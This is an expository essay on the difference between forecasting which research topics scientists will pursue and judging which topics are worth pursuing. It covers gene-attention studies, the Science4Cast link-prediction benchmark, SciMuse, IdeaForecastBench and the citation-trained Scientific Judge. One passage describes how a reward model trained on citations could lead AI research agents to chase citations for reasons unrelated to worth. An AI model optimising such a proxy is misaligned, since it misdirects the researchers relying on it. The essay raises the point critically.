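# Forecasting What Researchers Will Study Versus Judging What Is Worth Studying

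## Popular research and worthwhile research

Research forecasting means predicting which topics scientists will take up, which papers they will cite and which lines of work will lead to discoveries. Research evaluation, an older task, means deciding which projects deserve money, equipment and working time. The two overlap because good work often attracts followers. A forecast that many people will study a topic does not by itself show that more people should, though the inference is easy to make. That also depends on things the forecast leaves out, above all what the results would be good for and who else would produce them.

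A biology laboratory with the resources to study only one human gene could choose TERT, which many researchers already study. TERT codes for the working part of telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes, and the absence of telomerase keeps cells from multiplying to excess. The laboratory could instead choose C1orf106, a neglected gene that has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the large bowel. C1orf106 also turns up unusually often in experiments that compare gene activity. Yet *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) reports that nobody had followed it up until recently, when experiments on its protein showed that it helps stabilise the junctions between neighbouring cells.

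Suppose the laboratory had to choose before those experiments. It could ask four questions about each gene:

- Will people work on it?
- Will other researchers cite the resulting papers?
- Will the project succeed if the laboratory tries it?
- What would the world lose if the laboratory left it alone?

It was safe to predict that TERT would continue to generate papers and citations, and that other laboratories would be ready to do most of the work any one laboratory might do on it. The record for C1orf106 suggested that few papers would follow and gave little indication of the chance of success, but a laboratory that chose not to study it could not assume that another would.

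A *popularity forecast* predicts how much work or how many citations a topic, idea or paper will attract. *Worth* is how much good a research direction's results would do, by a stated standard, weighed against its cost and chance of success. *Marginal value* is what one more researcher adds to the work on a problem, given how many already work on it. *Counterfactual value* is the difference between what happens if you do the work and what happens if you don't, including what others would then do. For example, if the laboratory turns down C1orf106 and a rival takes it up a year later, the loss is roughly a year's use of the result. That may be a great deal for patients, but it is much less than the whole result. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity, such as citations, that stands in for one nobody can measure directly, such as worth.

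### The evidence each question needs

Publication records are enough to test a forecast of what researchers will study. Stoeger and colleagues gave a statistical model 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each of 12,948 human genes, and had it predict the number of papers on genes held back from its training. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Adding the number of papers on related genes in mice, flies, yeast and other model organisms raised the correlation to 0.87. The most useful features included the length of a gene and the abundance of its products across tissues, which biologists already suspected of making genes easy or hard to study with traditional methods. Such a forecast can be very accurate without estimating how useful the next paper on a gene would be.

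Developers usually check citation forecasts with a *time-split test*, in which they give a system only the literature up to a cutoff date and score its forecasts against what appeared later. Many of the newer forecasting systems are *language models*, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore compare abstracts or write research proposals. These models make the test harder to run. Citations take years to accumulate, and *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) identifies contamination as a difficulty, meaning that a model's training text may include the later papers. A correct answer would then reflect memory instead of foresight.

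Published papers are also a filtered sample. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi points out that they cover only research that was carried out and published, after strategy, funding and publication bias had removed other ideas. (Pursuitworthiness is the philosophers' term for whether an idea deserves work, as distinct from whether it is true.) Genetics offers a well-documented example. Little-studied genes are frequent hits in large-scale experiments, but *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* finds that they drop out when authors summarise and write up their results. A system that learned from the finished papers would learn to leave out these genes too.

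Existing literature can be evidence that a project is feasible, but researchers have to run the experiments to learn whether it will succeed. For example, Stoeger and colleagues found existing data to guide experiments on 83% of the genes that had never been studied in a full publication.

The loss from leaving a project alone is even harder to estimate, because past literature doesn't show what would have happened if one researcher had chosen differently. Khosrowi argues that the difficulty grows once scientists act on a system's recommendations, and that evaluation would then need careful experimental studies at the least. A study could, for example, give recommendations to some groups and withhold them from others, but the comparison would be imperfect because the groups read the same journals and respond to each other's results.

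### Two accounts of worth

Judging whether research is good requires a standard other than popularity, and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi took his from within science. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) lists three criteria by which scientists judge a contribution: plausibility, scientific value and originality. A contribution must be plausible enough in the light of current knowledge to deserve a hearing. Its scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of its subject. Its originality is measured by how much it surprises scientists. Originality rewards dissent, so it is in tension with the other two criteria, which favour conformity.

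Polanyi deliberately left practical benefit off the list because he thought it too unpredictable to guide science. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme for technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb, which Polanyi counted as a use of relativity, came within months. The story is good evidence that two very able people can fail to foresee an application, but weaker evidence for his general claim that guiding science towards public benefit is impossible, since such guidance only has to do better than chance across many projects.

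Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was concerned with public budgets and wanted the outside judgement that Polanyi distrusted. His essay *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964), first published in 1963 and reprinted in the anthology *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, proposes criteria for ranking fields that have little in common except government support. Two are internal to a field: whether it is ripe for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The other three are external. Technological merit is a field's usefulness for a technical goal already judged worthwhile. Social merit is its relevance to human welfare and values. Scientific merit, as Weinberg defines it, is how much the field contributes to and illuminates neighbouring sciences. He gave the external criteria more weight, but only for expensive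 science. He was happy for society to support small projects that scored zero on all three external criteria.

Weinberg then graded five fields. He rated molecular biology at or near the top on almost every criterion. High-energy physics had excellent people and plenty to do, but he rated it poorly on relevance to other sciences, to technology and to human affairs. He also objected to the resources it used, chiefly talented people whom other fields could use. The behavioural sciences had good workers and obvious relevance, but he doubted that they yet knew how to approach their important problems. A single overall score would not have shown that these last two fields fell short for different reasons.

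Victor Weisskopf, then head of the European physics laboratory CERN, accepted all three external criteria but reached the opposite verdict on high-energy physics. In *Two Open Letters*, published in June 1964, he argued that the structure of the proton and neutron lies at the centre of science because all matter depends on it. Weinberg answered that few researchers in other fields were waiting for the results, whereas in 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science. They agreed on most of the facts, but Weisskopf wanted insight into the nature of matter and space, while Weinberg wanted to remove obstacles to other people's work, and the same accelerator ranks differently under each aim. Both acknowledged that they were not disinterested, since Weisskopf ran an accelerator laboratory and Weinberg had a passion for nuclear energy, which he graded highly. Similarly,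 a charity for bowel disease and a laboratory interested in ageing cells could agree on every probability and still choose differently between the two genes.

### Why popularity might be a good sign

The best argument for trusting a field's choice of topics is that its researchers know a great deal. Polanyi compares scientists to helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Each watches for the next step that a newly fitted piece makes possible, and the group advances faster than it would under any director. Scientists choose problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for them. They also judge work in neighboring areas, so their overlapping competence extends across all of science. Scientists whose results survive this scrutiny get published, appointed and funded. When many able researchers converge on a topic, they have probably seen an opportunity there.

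The genetic data partly support this argument. According to Stoeger and colleagues, the most studied genes are about three to five times as likely as others to show signs of importance, such as sensitivity to damaging mutations or a link to human traits in genome-wide surveys. Practical difficulty also makes some neglect reasonable. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that understudied genes tend to be active at lower levels and in fewer tissues, and to be evolutionarily younger, which makes them hard to study with standard methods. Since the worth of a study depends partly on its cost and chance of success, a study of a difficult gene needs a larger potential benefit to justify the same effort.

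But attention to genes varies far more than their importance. Stoeger and colleagues found a 13-fold difference in average attention between the least and most studied genes. That gap alone does not prove waste, because effort need not be proportional to importance. If each additional paper on a gene adds less knowledge than the last, there is a case for spreading effort over many genes, though how evenly depends on how fast the returns fall. But if knowledge of a gene makes the next experiment on it more fruitful, it may be better to concentrate on fewer genes. The best allocation depends on the marginal value of further work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analyzed marginal value formally for a community that divides its researchers among rival methods of solving a single problem.

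### How attention and worth separate

In 1945 Britain's University Grants Committee feared that universities were filling posts according to fashion while more important subjects went short, so it asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The failure of the whole exercise shows only that those committees could not say convincingly what was missing, but Polanyi took it as proof that no central authority can improve on scientists' spontaneous choices.

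AI safety research has recently gone through a large shift that is hard to interpret. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Over the same years, work on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The release of chat models gave researchers new systems with new faults to study, so part of the change was surely a sensible response. Part may also have been fashion, and we can't tell from the shares how much.

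Funding can keep a topic popular after the original reason for its popularity has weakened. Across human genes, spending by the US National Institutes of Health correlates with the number of publications at 0.95. Stoeger and colleagues predicted that spending from features of the genes and the history of research on related genes, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 pieces of information about gene-disease links raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease information alone gave 0.43. Grants meant for exploratory or innovative research showed the same imbalance toward heavily studied genes. Junior scientists who work on less popular topics may also take a career risk, so individual caution reinforces the pattern.

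Visibility has a similar effect. The 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 account for 49% of the literature of 2015. Citation counts have related distortions. According to *SciImpact* (2026), they are still the main proxy in quantitative studies of impact, but *MIRAI* (2026) notes that they vary by field and disadvantage recent papers and early-career researchers. *MIRAI* therefore relies mainly on PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers. PageRank may identify milestone papers better, but it still measures attention.

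A little algebra shows how far a high score can mislead. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models a paper's citation score C as a mixture of its hidden scientific value T and an independent error, with both following bell curves centred on zero. The expected value of a paper with score c is then

E[T | C = c] = ρ²c,

where ρ is the correlation between citations and value. If ρ were 0.5, a paper four units above average in citations would have an expected value only one unit above average, and the other three units would be inflation. The formula is kinder to citations than it first looks, though. Expected value still rises with c whenever ρ is above zero, so somebody who knew nothing but the scores would do best to pick the highest. That reassurance fails if the error favours whole classes of work, such as genes with an early start, because the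 ranking between classes is then wrong as well.

Weinberg saw a related weakness in expert panels, whose members share the enthusiasms of the field they judge. He thought the literature of a narrow specialty has the same weakness, because its authors and referees accept the same unstated assumptions. Citations within such a specialty, like the votes of its panel, come from people who share the field's outlook. Weinberg proposed adding people from neighbouring fields to the panels.

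Even when everybody is right about a topic's importance, one more team working on it may add almost nothing because others are already doing the same work. An important problem attracts several teams, and their papers attract citations, but one team's withdrawal may change little except the date of the result, as in the race over the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A forecast that a worthwhile topic will be popular can therefore be correct without showing how much another team would contribute.

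### Why AI made the question practical

For a long time, the question of what is worth studying was mainly one for scientists and their funders. Software designers began to face it too when AI systems moved from carrying out research tasks towards setting the agenda. In 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a set of cooperating language-model programs that generate, criticise and rank hypotheses about a problem. Khosrowi recounts a trial in which its top-ranked hypothesis about gene transfer in bacteria matched a mechanism that a group at Imperial College London had already confirmed but not yet published. The match is impressive evidence that the system could find a good hypothesis, but that particular answer made almost no difference because the group already had it. The researchers did say that some of the other suggestions opened new lines of work.

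*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* observes that people still choose most of the problems that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) work on. Agents increasingly have to decide which direction to follow within those problems, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns of a pull towards whatever is measurable and rich in data. In its example, a system searching for solid battery electrolytes can readily optimise how well a material conducts ions without considering whether anyone could manufacture or recycle it.

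Training could build such a preference into AI agents. A *reward model* scores another model's outputs during training, and the second model learns to produce outputs that score well. If the reward model has learned from citations, the second model learns to pursue whatever earns citations, including for reasons unrelated to worth. A scientist with poor judgement misdirects one laboratory, but thousands of agents trained on the same scores could all crowd into the same topics. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) credits the strong and varied tastes of human researchers with letting a community explore several directions in depth. It instructs each agent to consider whether it has its own taste or merely follows leaderboards and other agents, then to adopt a guiding idea and keep to it after the next failed experiment.

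## Science4Cast: predicting topics and recommending them

Science4Cast is a benchmark for predicting which ideas AI researchers will combine next. It grew out of a competition that ran from August to November 2021. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) compares ten methods for this task, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2023. Contestants only had to predict, but the organisers hoped that prediction would lead to a program that could read the literature and suggest research topics to individual scientists.

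### How the benchmark works

Krenn and colleagues started from 143,000 papers on AI and machine learning posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1992 and 2020. A keyword program picked phrases out of the titles and abstracts, and after cleaning, 64,719 remained as concepts, such as "decision tree" and "support vector machine". Each concept is a node in a network. When two concepts appear together in a title or abstract, a link with the paper's date connects them. The network has almost 18 million different links, and the dates make it possible to rebuild it as it stood in any earlier year.

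Entrants in the contest received the network up to 2017 and had to predict which unlinked concepts would be linked by 2020. One entry, *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022), mentions an assistant for choosing research subjects as a possible use. The full benchmark tests predictions one, three or five years ahead. Each method ranks 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they are to become linked, and the organisers check the ranking against links in later papers. Only about 1–3% of the pairs become linked.

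The score is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best methods reached 0.93 for pairs that went on to share at least one paper. For pairs that went on to share three or more, they passed 0.995, which surprised Krenn and colleagues so much that they ran extra tests for leaks in the data.

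Some of this success needs no machine learning at all. One entry scored each pair by the formula

s = k₁ + k₂,

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of links the two concepts already have. It beat some of the trained models, though never the best ones. Another simple method, which counts the neighbours that two concepts share, often came close to the best. Concepts that are already popular tend to gain more links, and concepts from the same neighbourhood tend to meet. Both facts help a popularity forecast, but neither tells you much about what a new combination would be good for.

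A link can also mean very little. The ten best-connected concepts include "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale". A forecast that some technique will soon appear in an abstract with "experimental result" is very likely correct but won't help anyone looking for a project.

### From new links to cited links

Krenn and colleagues acknowledged that predicting a link does not show whether it is important. They proposed adding a measure of success, such as the citations a new link would receive. Gu and Krenn (2024) did this for optics and quantum physics in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*. Their network has 37,960 concepts and draws its links from 21 million papers. Each link includes the citations of all the papers that created it.

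Gu and Krenn trained a neural network to predict whether two concepts with no link in 2016 would gather, say, 100 citations as a pair by 2019. Its inputs were 141 quantities for each pair, 41 describing the pair's position in the concept network and 100 describing past citations. They then applied it to 10 million pairs still unlinked in 2019 and checked the predictions against the 2022 results. With the threshold at 100 citations, the AUC was 0.948. The highest-ranked pairs gathered more than a thousand times as many citations as the average pair, though the average was only 0.029.

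Much of that score seems to come from predicting whether anybody will write a paper combining the pair, which is easier than predicting its citations. Most pairs stay uncombined and so cannot earn citations. Gu and Krenn therefore ran a harder test on pairs that did become linked, in which the model had to separate those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. On the later period, the AUC fell to about 0.67. That is clearly better than guessing, so the model has learned something about citations themselves. But the result is modest, even though the test leaves out pairs with 6 to 99 citations, which should make the two groups easier to tell apart.

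The citation counts are also crude, since every pair of concepts in a paper's title and abstract gets the paper's full count. One of Gu and Krenn's example papers, on estimating background light in microscope images, has 12 concepts and therefore 66 pairs. The 12 include both "neural network" and "neural net". Each pair gets all 38 of the paper's citations, whether or not the combination had anything to do with why people cited the paper.

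When Gu and Krenn ranked every pair still unlinked in January 2023, "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" came first. They call this pair a very high-risk bet. It seems to have ranked first because each phrase attracts a lot of research. They then narrowed the list to pairs that match the interests of particular scientists. For a specialist in quantum optics and a colleague in biophysics, the top suggestions included "microfluidic channel" with "Kerr resonator", a device in which intense light changes how light travels.

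### From forecasts to suggestions

The shift from forecasting topics to recommending them is already under way in the Science4Cast paper, which describes predicting what scientists will work on as "a first crucial step for suggesting new topics". The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *Artificial intelligence predicts the future of artificial intelligence research* also presents prediction as only a first step, and quotes Krenn's ambition to build something "almost like an artificial muse".

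SciMuse, a system for suggesting research ideas, provides the most direct evidence on whether a citation forecast improves a suggestion. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had GPT-4 write proposals for joint projects between research group leaders of the Max Planck Society. Each participant received 48 proposals. GPT-4 based a third of them on a pair of concepts with high predicted citations, a third on a random pair, and the rest on only the titles of the two researchers' recent papers. The 110 participants rated 4,451 proposals from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting).

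| Starting point | Mean rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with high predicted citations | 2.35 | 23.3% |
| Random pair | 2.45 | 25.2% |
| Paper titles only | 2.41 | 26.2% |

The citation forecast did not visibly help. The gap between the first two rows is 1.94 standard errors, which is weak evidence that it did slight harm. Gu and Krenn also found that heavily cited concepts raise a pair's predicted citations but tend to make the resulting proposal less interesting, which may be the reason. Interest is different from worth, since a group leader may be bored by a project that is important and obvious, and Gu and Krenn themselves treat interest as an early signal, separate from importance and feasibility. GPT-4 may also have blurred the differences between good and bad pairs when it turned them into prose. Still, if predicted citations were a good guide to what is worth studying,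 we would expect experienced scientists to prefer the first group at least slightly.

Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models*, applied the method to materials science and gave the model information about what the concepts mean. Their best AUC was 0.943. The raw counts they published show that, when links are rare, a model with such a high score can still produce mostly false positives. Of 2 million test pairs, 307 became linked between 2020 and 2022. At its standard cut-off, the best model flagged about 165,000 pairs, including 253 of the 307. About one in 650 flagged pairs therefore became linked, which is ten times the rate for pairs drawn at random, but the list is still far too long to read through. Of the new links, 94.5% joined concepts that already had a neighbour in common.

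Marwitz and colleagues do not regard the false alarms as a defect in themselves, because a combination that nobody took up may still be sound science. That seems right, but it means that forecasting accuracy is no longer the standard, since a suggestion can be good even if the forecast behind it was wrong. To judge the suggestions by a different standard, they interviewed ten materials scientists, who sorted 292 of them. The scientists found 77 interesting, 99 nonsensical or impossible to understand, and 107 already known or trivial, and were unsure about the other nine.

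Newer benchmarks go beyond predicting pairs of phrases. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) set seven tasks on 98,000 recent AI papers, including predicting who will collaborate, which earlier work a team will build on and how the share of each topic will change. They also chained their models to simulate a year of research. The simulated papers were less varied and less novel than the ones people wrote in the same period. No one filtered out the dull ones, as a working scientist would, so this is only weak evidence of what might happen if a community took its projects from such models.

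In IdeaForecastBench, language models write their forecasts as research ideas. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, used 52 machine learning topics and 12 monthly cutoff dates, for a total of 624 rounds. In each round, a model receives earlier papers on the topic, or a summary of them, and proposes five ideas. A second model judges whether any paper from roughly the next four months matches any of the ideas. Given a one-paragraph summary of recent work, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 76% of rounds, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had at least one in 95%.

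Qwen2.5's advantage may come partly from vagueness, because a vague idea matches more papers. It would be odd if the smaller model understood the field better. Li and colleagues had a sample of the forecasts assessed for breadth without reference to the outcomes, and Qwen2.5's ideas were broader. They could not determine how much of the advantage came from vagueness, and they state that a match does not measure scientific value. A vague idea that is bound to come true is close to useless for an agent choosing its next project.

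### Likely, unlikely and good

In March 2026, Khosrowi objected to treating forecasts as recommendations at all. Khosrowi argues that developers switch between the two terms and risk a version of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to happen from what does happen. A connection between two ideas is not good just because researchers will probably make it, or because they probably won't. Some systems, such as Sourati and Evans's, are designed to find work that people are unlikely to do, but a connection may be neglected because it leads nowhere. A recommendation therefore needs an independent standard of worth, and Khosrowi finds none in this literature.

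This objection is a little harsh on Krenn and colleagues, who said that their predictions leave importance open, and even that the most predictable links may be the least surprising. But their remedy was to predict citations, which is another forecast of attention, so the same objection applies to it. The objection also doesn't show that likelihood is worthless as evidence of importance. The most studied human genes are somewhat more likely than others to be important, and the same may hold for the most predictable links. How far to trust likelihood as evidence depends on what makes a link likely.

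Here Khosrowi separates what a system is trained to predict from the qualities that people hope will come along with it, such as novelty or significance. Whether two ideas become linked depends on several things at once:

- how well the ideas fit together under current theory
- how funding panels judge work on the combination
- how visible the existing research on each idea is
- how much money and influence the interested researchers have
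- whether the people who know one idea are in contact with the people who know the other

Only the first item is mainly about the science. To be accurate, a link predictor has to account for the others too, and it can do so without data on grants or friendships because these have already shaped the links it learns from. Suppose two combinations are equally promising, but the experts on the first work on the same corridor and the experts on the second have never met. A good forecaster will rank the first combination higher, but a good adviser would probably mention the second, since the experts on the first will find it without help.

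Khosrowi sets three conditions for calling a recommendation a good intervention. It must be clear which values the system promotes, the research community must accept those values, and following the recommendation must serve them. Khosrowi argues that current systems fail the first condition.

Khosrowi doubts that the work can be neatly divided between people who decide what matters and software that finds efficient ways to pursue it, because researchers often discover what they value during the research. Concerns about fairness in machine learning, for instance, arose from the research and then changed its direction. Scientists in a hurry to publish might also skip the reflection that this division requires of them. The complaint that existing systems mostly give users no way to state their values seems less serious for systems built on language models, because users can describe their aims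 in plain words. It is harder to check whether the system's rankings then respect those aims.

Khosrowi also worries that systems trained on past papers will be better at recombining familiar ideas than at finding new ways to think about a subject. Science4Cast has this limitation by design, because its list of concepts is fixed and it cannot predict work on an idea that has no name yet. Krenn and colleagues list generating new concepts as an open problem.

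### Five ways to change what gets discovered

Khosrowi draws a diagram of all possible discoveries. A horizontal line divides those worth pursuing, above, from those not worth pursuing, below. Two overlapping shapes lie across the line. One contains the discoveries people would reach without forecasting and recommending systems, and the other those they would reach with them. The regions of the diagram represent five possible effects of using these systems.

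| Effect | Discoveries concerned | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Reached with or without the system | Brings them forward |
| Expansion | Worthwhile, reached only with the system | Adds them |
| Misdirection | Not worthwhile, reached only with the system | Draws effort towards them |
| Foreclosure | Worthwhile, reached only without the system | Causes people to miss them |
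| Prevention | Not worthwhile, reached only without the system | Spares people the effort |

(Khosrowi's text places prevention in the region reached only with the system, but the definitions put it in the region reached only without.)

The laboratory that had to choose between the crowded gene TERT and the neglected C1orf106 could be an example of foreclosure or expansion. It would be foreclosure if the laboratory had been about to study C1orf106, a popularity forecast led it to study TERT instead, and nobody else took up C1orf106. It would be expansion if a recommendation led the laboratory to study C1orf106 when it would otherwise have studied TERT, and nobody else was going to study C1orf106.

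The overlap in the middle of the diagram also extends below the line, because people pursue many poor projects without help from software. A system that speeds up everything they were going to do speeds up those projects too. Even for the good projects, the gain is only the time saved. As Khosrowi points out, anyone who counts acceleration as a clear benefit has to assume that most of what researchers would do anyway is worth doing.

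Foreclosure is the hardest of the five to observe because a quietly dropped project leaves no record, whereas a misdirected one produces disappointing papers.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

All five effects depend on researchers reacting to the system's output. Khosrowi connects this with *performativity*, the power of a published prediction to change the outcome it predicts. A forecast that a bank will run short of money can lead customers to withdraw their savings and so cause the shortage. An alarming forecast of an epidemic can have the opposite effect, because people stay at home and so prevent the worst of it.

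The same can happen with research topics. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly between two equally worthwhile topics, A and B, and would stay there if nothing influenced them. A well-known system then publishes a forecast that 80 of them will be working on A next year. If nobody read the forecast, it would be wrong by 30 people. But 30 researchers on B read it, decide that A is where the grants and citations will be, and switch. Now 80 work on A, so the forecast is correct.

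The forecast's accuracy has gone from poor to perfect, so it will pass every later check, but neither topic is worth more than before. The field may even be worse off. If the results on each topic grow with the square root of the number of people working on it, the forecast has reduced the total by about 5%, from √50 + √50 (about 14.1) to √80 + √20 (about 13.4).

Khosrowi notes that some researchers will instead avoid a predicted topic to escape competition. If 30 people had left A for that reason, only 20 would have remained, and the forecast would have been off by 60. It is hard to predict which reaction will be more common, and the reaction may differ between a student who needs a safe publication and a professor who wants to be first.

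The forecasters have paid some attention to this effect. Gu and Krenn took part in a later project on quantum physics, and Leiden University's *Can AI predict the future of quantum science?* (2025) presents the project's influence as an advantage. The analysis identifies connections that help researchers find each other, so AI "also helps create" the future of the field. That may well be a benefit, but it means that the system's later accuracy will partly reflect its own influence.

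This is why Khosrowi distinguishes two kinds of test. Tests on past literature are "off-policy", a machine learning term meaning here that the forecasts could not have affected the outcomes. The time-split tests of Science4Cast and its successors are of this kind. Nobody who wrote a paper in 2019 had seen the predictions for 2019 made by entrants in the 2021 contest. A high score therefore shows that the system has learned how researchers choose topics, and perhaps something about the subject matter. Since people produced every paper in the test without the system, a high score is evidence for acceleration but does not settle whether the system would have the other four effects.

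"On-policy" tests use papers that researchers wrote after seeing the forecasts. A high score may then mean that the system identified good work early, that it predicted a fashion, or that it started one. If rising accuracy leads a funding agency to rely more on the system, and more researchers then choose the topics the agency funds, accuracy will rise again, even if the topics are not worth studying. The resulting papers then become training data for the next version.

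### Why use forecasts at all

The best reply to Khosrowi is that searching the literature is slow and forecasts can shorten it. Pascal Friederich, the senior author of the materials study, told Physics World that the method is an analytic tool for finding ideas and collaborations more effectively, not an "invention machine". If so, it hardly matters that three in four suggestions interest no one. Marwitz and colleagues' half-hour interviews produced an average of about eight interesting ideas each, and a scientist can discard the rest in minutes. One suggestion was to combine conventional ceramics with graphene oxide. Marwitz and colleagues report promising results in battery cells from early, unpublished measurements on such a material, iron oxide grown directly onto layers of graphene.

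Better filters would make the search even easier. Gu and Krenn trained a small model on the SciMuse ratings and had it rank unseen proposals. Of its top five, 49% had received a 4 or 5, against roughly a quarter of all proposals. The model predicted what experts find interesting, which is closer to a judgement of the idea than a citation count is. They have not yet tested whether new proposals chosen this way would also rate higher.

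Faster research is valuable when the work is good, because people can use the results sooner. A defender can also point out that scientists followed fashion long before anyone wrote software to predict it. Khosrowi accepts that many of these problems affect human choices too, but answers that automation standardises them and spreads them more widely. Laboratories with different prejudices at least make different mistakes. But a single shared system is easier to inspect and correct than a thousand laboratories, which Khosrowi also grants in principle.

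Neither side can settle the matter with the evidence so far. Khosrowi recommends simulating researchers who respond to forecasts and studying how recommendations shift when the developers change the target. Both take few resources and are worth doing, but a simulation depends on its assumptions about how scientists react, which is the main unknown, so settling the matter would require studies with real scientists.

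One way to separate a system's accuracy from its influence is to randomise which forecasts are published. Suppose a system picks its 2,000 most promising pairs of concepts, publishes a random half and seals the rest. Three years later, researchers have taken up 120 of the 1,000 published pairs and 80 of the 1,000 sealed ones. The sealed half shows how well the system predicts when it has no influence. The extra 40 in the published half measure its influence, but may overstate it, because some researchers may have left sealed topics for published ones.

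Reviewers who do not know which pairs were published could then grade the resulting work. Suppose the sealed projects averaged 6 out of 10 and the published ones 5.5. If 80 of the published projects would have happened anyway at the usual standard, the 40 additional projects must have averaged 4.5. The forecast would have been accurate and influential, but it would have steered people into weaker work. If the published projects averaged 6.5 instead, the additional ones would have averaged 7.5, and the system would look very useful.

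That design would not reveal what people gave up. To measure foreclosure, the experimenters would have to randomise the researchers as well. Some departments would receive the system's forecasts, others would receive random suggestions in the same format, and a third set would receive nothing. Everyone would be told in advance that the suggestions might be random. Whole departments are better units than individuals because colleagues talk. The reviewers would have to grade everything the departments produced, including work unrelated to the suggestions. SciMuse did part of this by using random pairs and working scientists, but it only collected ratings. A full trial would take years, and the reviewers would need to agree at the start on what counts as a good result.

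## Scientific Judge: learning taste from citations

Scientific Judge is a language model that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used it as a reward model to train Scientific Thinker, another model that writes research ideas. This training can pass the Judge's mistakes about research on to the Thinker, whereas people who receive forecasts from Science4Cast and its successors can ignore them.

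"Research taste" usually means the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. Tong and colleagues use "scientific taste" more narrowly, to mean the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, which they measure by citations. They draw on David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as the scientific community's verdict. That is a reasonable starting point, but people cite papers for many reasons besides admiring them, such as having used a paper's software or having seen that others cite it.

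### Impact as expected citations

For a paper p, let cₜ(p) be the number of new citations it receives in year t after publication. Tong and colleagues define its impact as

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …,

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs on forever. The total may be infinite, so they compare two papers by the difference between their running totals in the long run. A paper that gains ten citations every year ranks above one that gains eight, even though both totals grow without limit.

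Nobody can count all the citations a paper will ever receive, so the labels are based on the citations papers had already received. By the end of 2025, a paper from 2010 had had fifteen years to collect citations, while one from late 2024 had had about a year. Some papers that gain recognition late will therefore have the wrong label, a weakness that Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

The dataset for Scientific Judge draws on 2.1 million papers posted to arXiv through 2024. Each pair contains two papers from the same subcategory with similar dates, because otherwise a model could do well just by picking older papers from bigger fields. The papers' citation counts also had to differ by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 75 citations would be excluded, for example, because the gap is only 25%. That left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

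During training, the model answers A or B eight times for each pair, writing out its reasoning before each answer. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each score with the average of the eight. If six answers are right, the average is 0.75, and the method makes those six somewhat more likely and discourages the two wrong ones more strongly. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that pair. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

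### How well the Judge predicts

The main version of the Judge started as Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Tong and colleagues tested it on several sets of pairs, most of them further apart than the training pairs.

| Test | Pairs | Minimum gap within a pair | 30B Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 32 citations and 50% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 12 or 32 citations, depending on field, and 50% | 83.1% |
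| Review scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 611 | Top 10% against bottom 10% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 96 points and 50% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 24 citations and 75% | 70.6% |

The model sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and its answer counts as correct only if it picks the right paper both times. A model that flipped a coin each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score zero. On an earlier test of 728 pairs, training raised a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 7.0% to 72.1%, but part of that rise must have come from learning to answer consistently. Even so, this small model got within nine points of the 30B Judge, so much of what separates highly cited papers from the rest may be fairly easy to spot.

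GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general OpenAI model with no special training for this task, scored 81.6% on the main test. The Judge leads by 11 pairs in 1,000, but each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so this is best read as a tie. On the earlier test, the Judge scored 80.6% and the best general model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.7%. General models have improved since, so that lead may be gone. The Judge is still much smaller, which matters because it has to make a hundred thousand comparisons while training another model.

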